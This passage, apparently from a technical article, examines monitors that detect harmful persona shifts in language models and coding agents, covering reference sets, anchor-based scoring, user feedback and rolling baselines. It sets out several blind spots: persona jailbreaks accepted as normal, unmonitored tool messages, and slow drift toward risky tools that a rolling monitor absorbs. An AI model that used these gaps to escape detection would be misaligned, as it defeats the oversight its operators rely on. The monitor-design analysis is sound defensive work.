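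Developers also have to decide whose requests make a persona expected. In a persona-based jailbreak, the request for a character is itself the attack, so a detector that accepts any persona the user asks for will treat the result as normal. A detector that accepts only personas from the operator's system prompt can still catch these attacks, but it may also raise an alarm whenever a user asks for a pirate story. A compromise is to accept unusual voices that users request and check separately for harmful content, probably with a classifier trained on labelled failures.

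### Widening the reference set

Chen and colleagues collected safe data covering many kinds of task, but FreqMask-KM still flagged many ordinary requests for help. An obvious remedy is to record more kinds of normal reply. This requires no labelled failures, although someone has to check that the added replies are harmless.

A wider reference set makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose Assistant replies have a standard deviation of 1 along a persona direction. The developer adds role-played replies with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, and these make up 10% of the new reference set. The combined variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so the standard deviation rises to 1.84. A shift of 4 from the mean now has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.2 instead of 4.

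A Gaussian mixture can avoid some of this loss by fitting separate components to the Assistant and to role-play. But once the reference set includes villains' speeches from stories, the detector will also treat a villain's voice in a reply about tax as normal, unless it conditions on the request.

An operator facing too many alarms might raise the detector's threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that this also makes the detector miss more unsafe inputs, and that relying on such a detector alone could be less safe than using a well-calibrated supervised classifier. They don't recommend unsupervised methods as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

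### Correcting the detector's mistakes

Another option is to collect the cases a detector gets wrong and add them to its examples. *Nautilus Compass* does this in a monitor for coding agents such as Claude Code. The monitor uses text embeddings of the user's prompts, so its results are only indirect evidence about activations.

It compares each prompt with short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking past notes before starting on a problem, and negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as writing an API key into a file. The score is

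*score* = (similarity to the closest positive anchors) − (similarity to the closest negative anchors)

where each similarity is a weighted average over three anchors. A low score triggers an alert.

The developer tested the monitor on 100 handwritten prompts, half of which described bad practice. The monitor classed 23 of those 50 as acceptable. The developer rewrote ten of the 23 as general statements and added them to the 25 negative anchors, which raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.923. The additions were failures that the monitor had missed, although *Nautilus Compass* calls them hard false positives. Adding labelled failures in this way can raise recall but may not reduce false alarms.

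The gain is also inflated, as the paper acknowledges, because the additions and the test used the same prompts. The reported AUROC is 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, which a language model labelled.

Two other parts of the system do address false alarms. The first is user feedback. When a user marks an alert as false, the monitor multiplies the weight of the negative anchor responsible by 0.7 and adds the prompt as a positive anchor. A correct alert multiplies the weight by 1.1. Three false alarms reduce an anchor's weight from 1 to 0.34, and restoring it takes about eleven correct alerts. In the meantime, the anchor has less effect on the score, so the monitor is more likely to miss real cases of the mistake that the anchor describes. The system accepts new anchors and weights automatically only if they improve the AUROC on the labelled test prompts, but this safeguard protects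 detection only of the kinds of failure that those prompts contain.

The second is a filter that skips messages the coding software inserts into the conversation, such as tool notifications, because their technical vocabulary often resembled a negative anchor. It reduced false alarms by an estimated 80% in the developer's own sessions. The filter uses information about where a message came from, which the message's embedding might not show. But the monitor can't react if one of these messages leads the agent astray.

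An activation-based detector could also add reviewed false alarms to its reference set, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but this would make failures close to those replies harder to detect.

### Why a rolling reference absorbs slow drift

Normal traffic changes over time, so a developer may want to rebuild the reference set automatically from the most recent replies. Harmless novelty then stops causing alarms without anyone having to review it. But the reference set will also adapt to a persona that changes slowly, so that change may not cause an alarm either.

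Suppose a model's average reply moves by 0.1 standard deviations a day along some persona direction, and the detector compares each day's replies with the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags about 15 days behind, so the measured departure levels off at about 1.5 standard deviations, even though after 100 days the model has moved 10 standard deviations from where it started.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated a similar case with an agent that chooses among six tools. Over 250 steps, the probability that it chose a safe tool fell from 75% to 15%, with most of the difference going to moderately risky tools. The agent never broke a rule, so the system that enforced the rules raised no alarm.

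One monitor compared the agent's tool use with the agent's recent history. Its score rose to 0.388 at step 261 but fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still drifting. A second monitor used a reference frozen at the start and also accounted for each tool's risk. Its score crossed a threshold of 0.20 at step 256 and ended at 0.217.

The simulation is weak evidence about personas because it measured tool frequencies rather than activations and used a single random seed. The rolling score also ended higher than the frozen one, but the two are on different scales, so the experiment doesn't show that the rolling monitor worked better or that the frozen one would raise an alarm sooner. The relevant result is that the rolling score fell, though it fell by only 0.039 and 0.026 in two other drift scenarios. Fernandez expects it to approach zero over a long enough period, but the results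 of the longer simulations, of 1,000 steps, include only the frozen score.

Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-based monitor has the same weakness, but it develops faster. The monitor widens its normal range after every alarm, so a second conversation that is equally extreme in the same direction doesn't trigger another alarm.

It is safer to keep the original reference set permanently and add only replies that someone has reviewed. Before each update, the developer can also measure how far the proposed set's average is from the original's. A large total shift is worth investigating even if each update was small. If the developer deliberately changes the default persona, the original reference set becomes obsolete, and someone has to record a new one and read enough of the replies to check that the new persona is acceptable.
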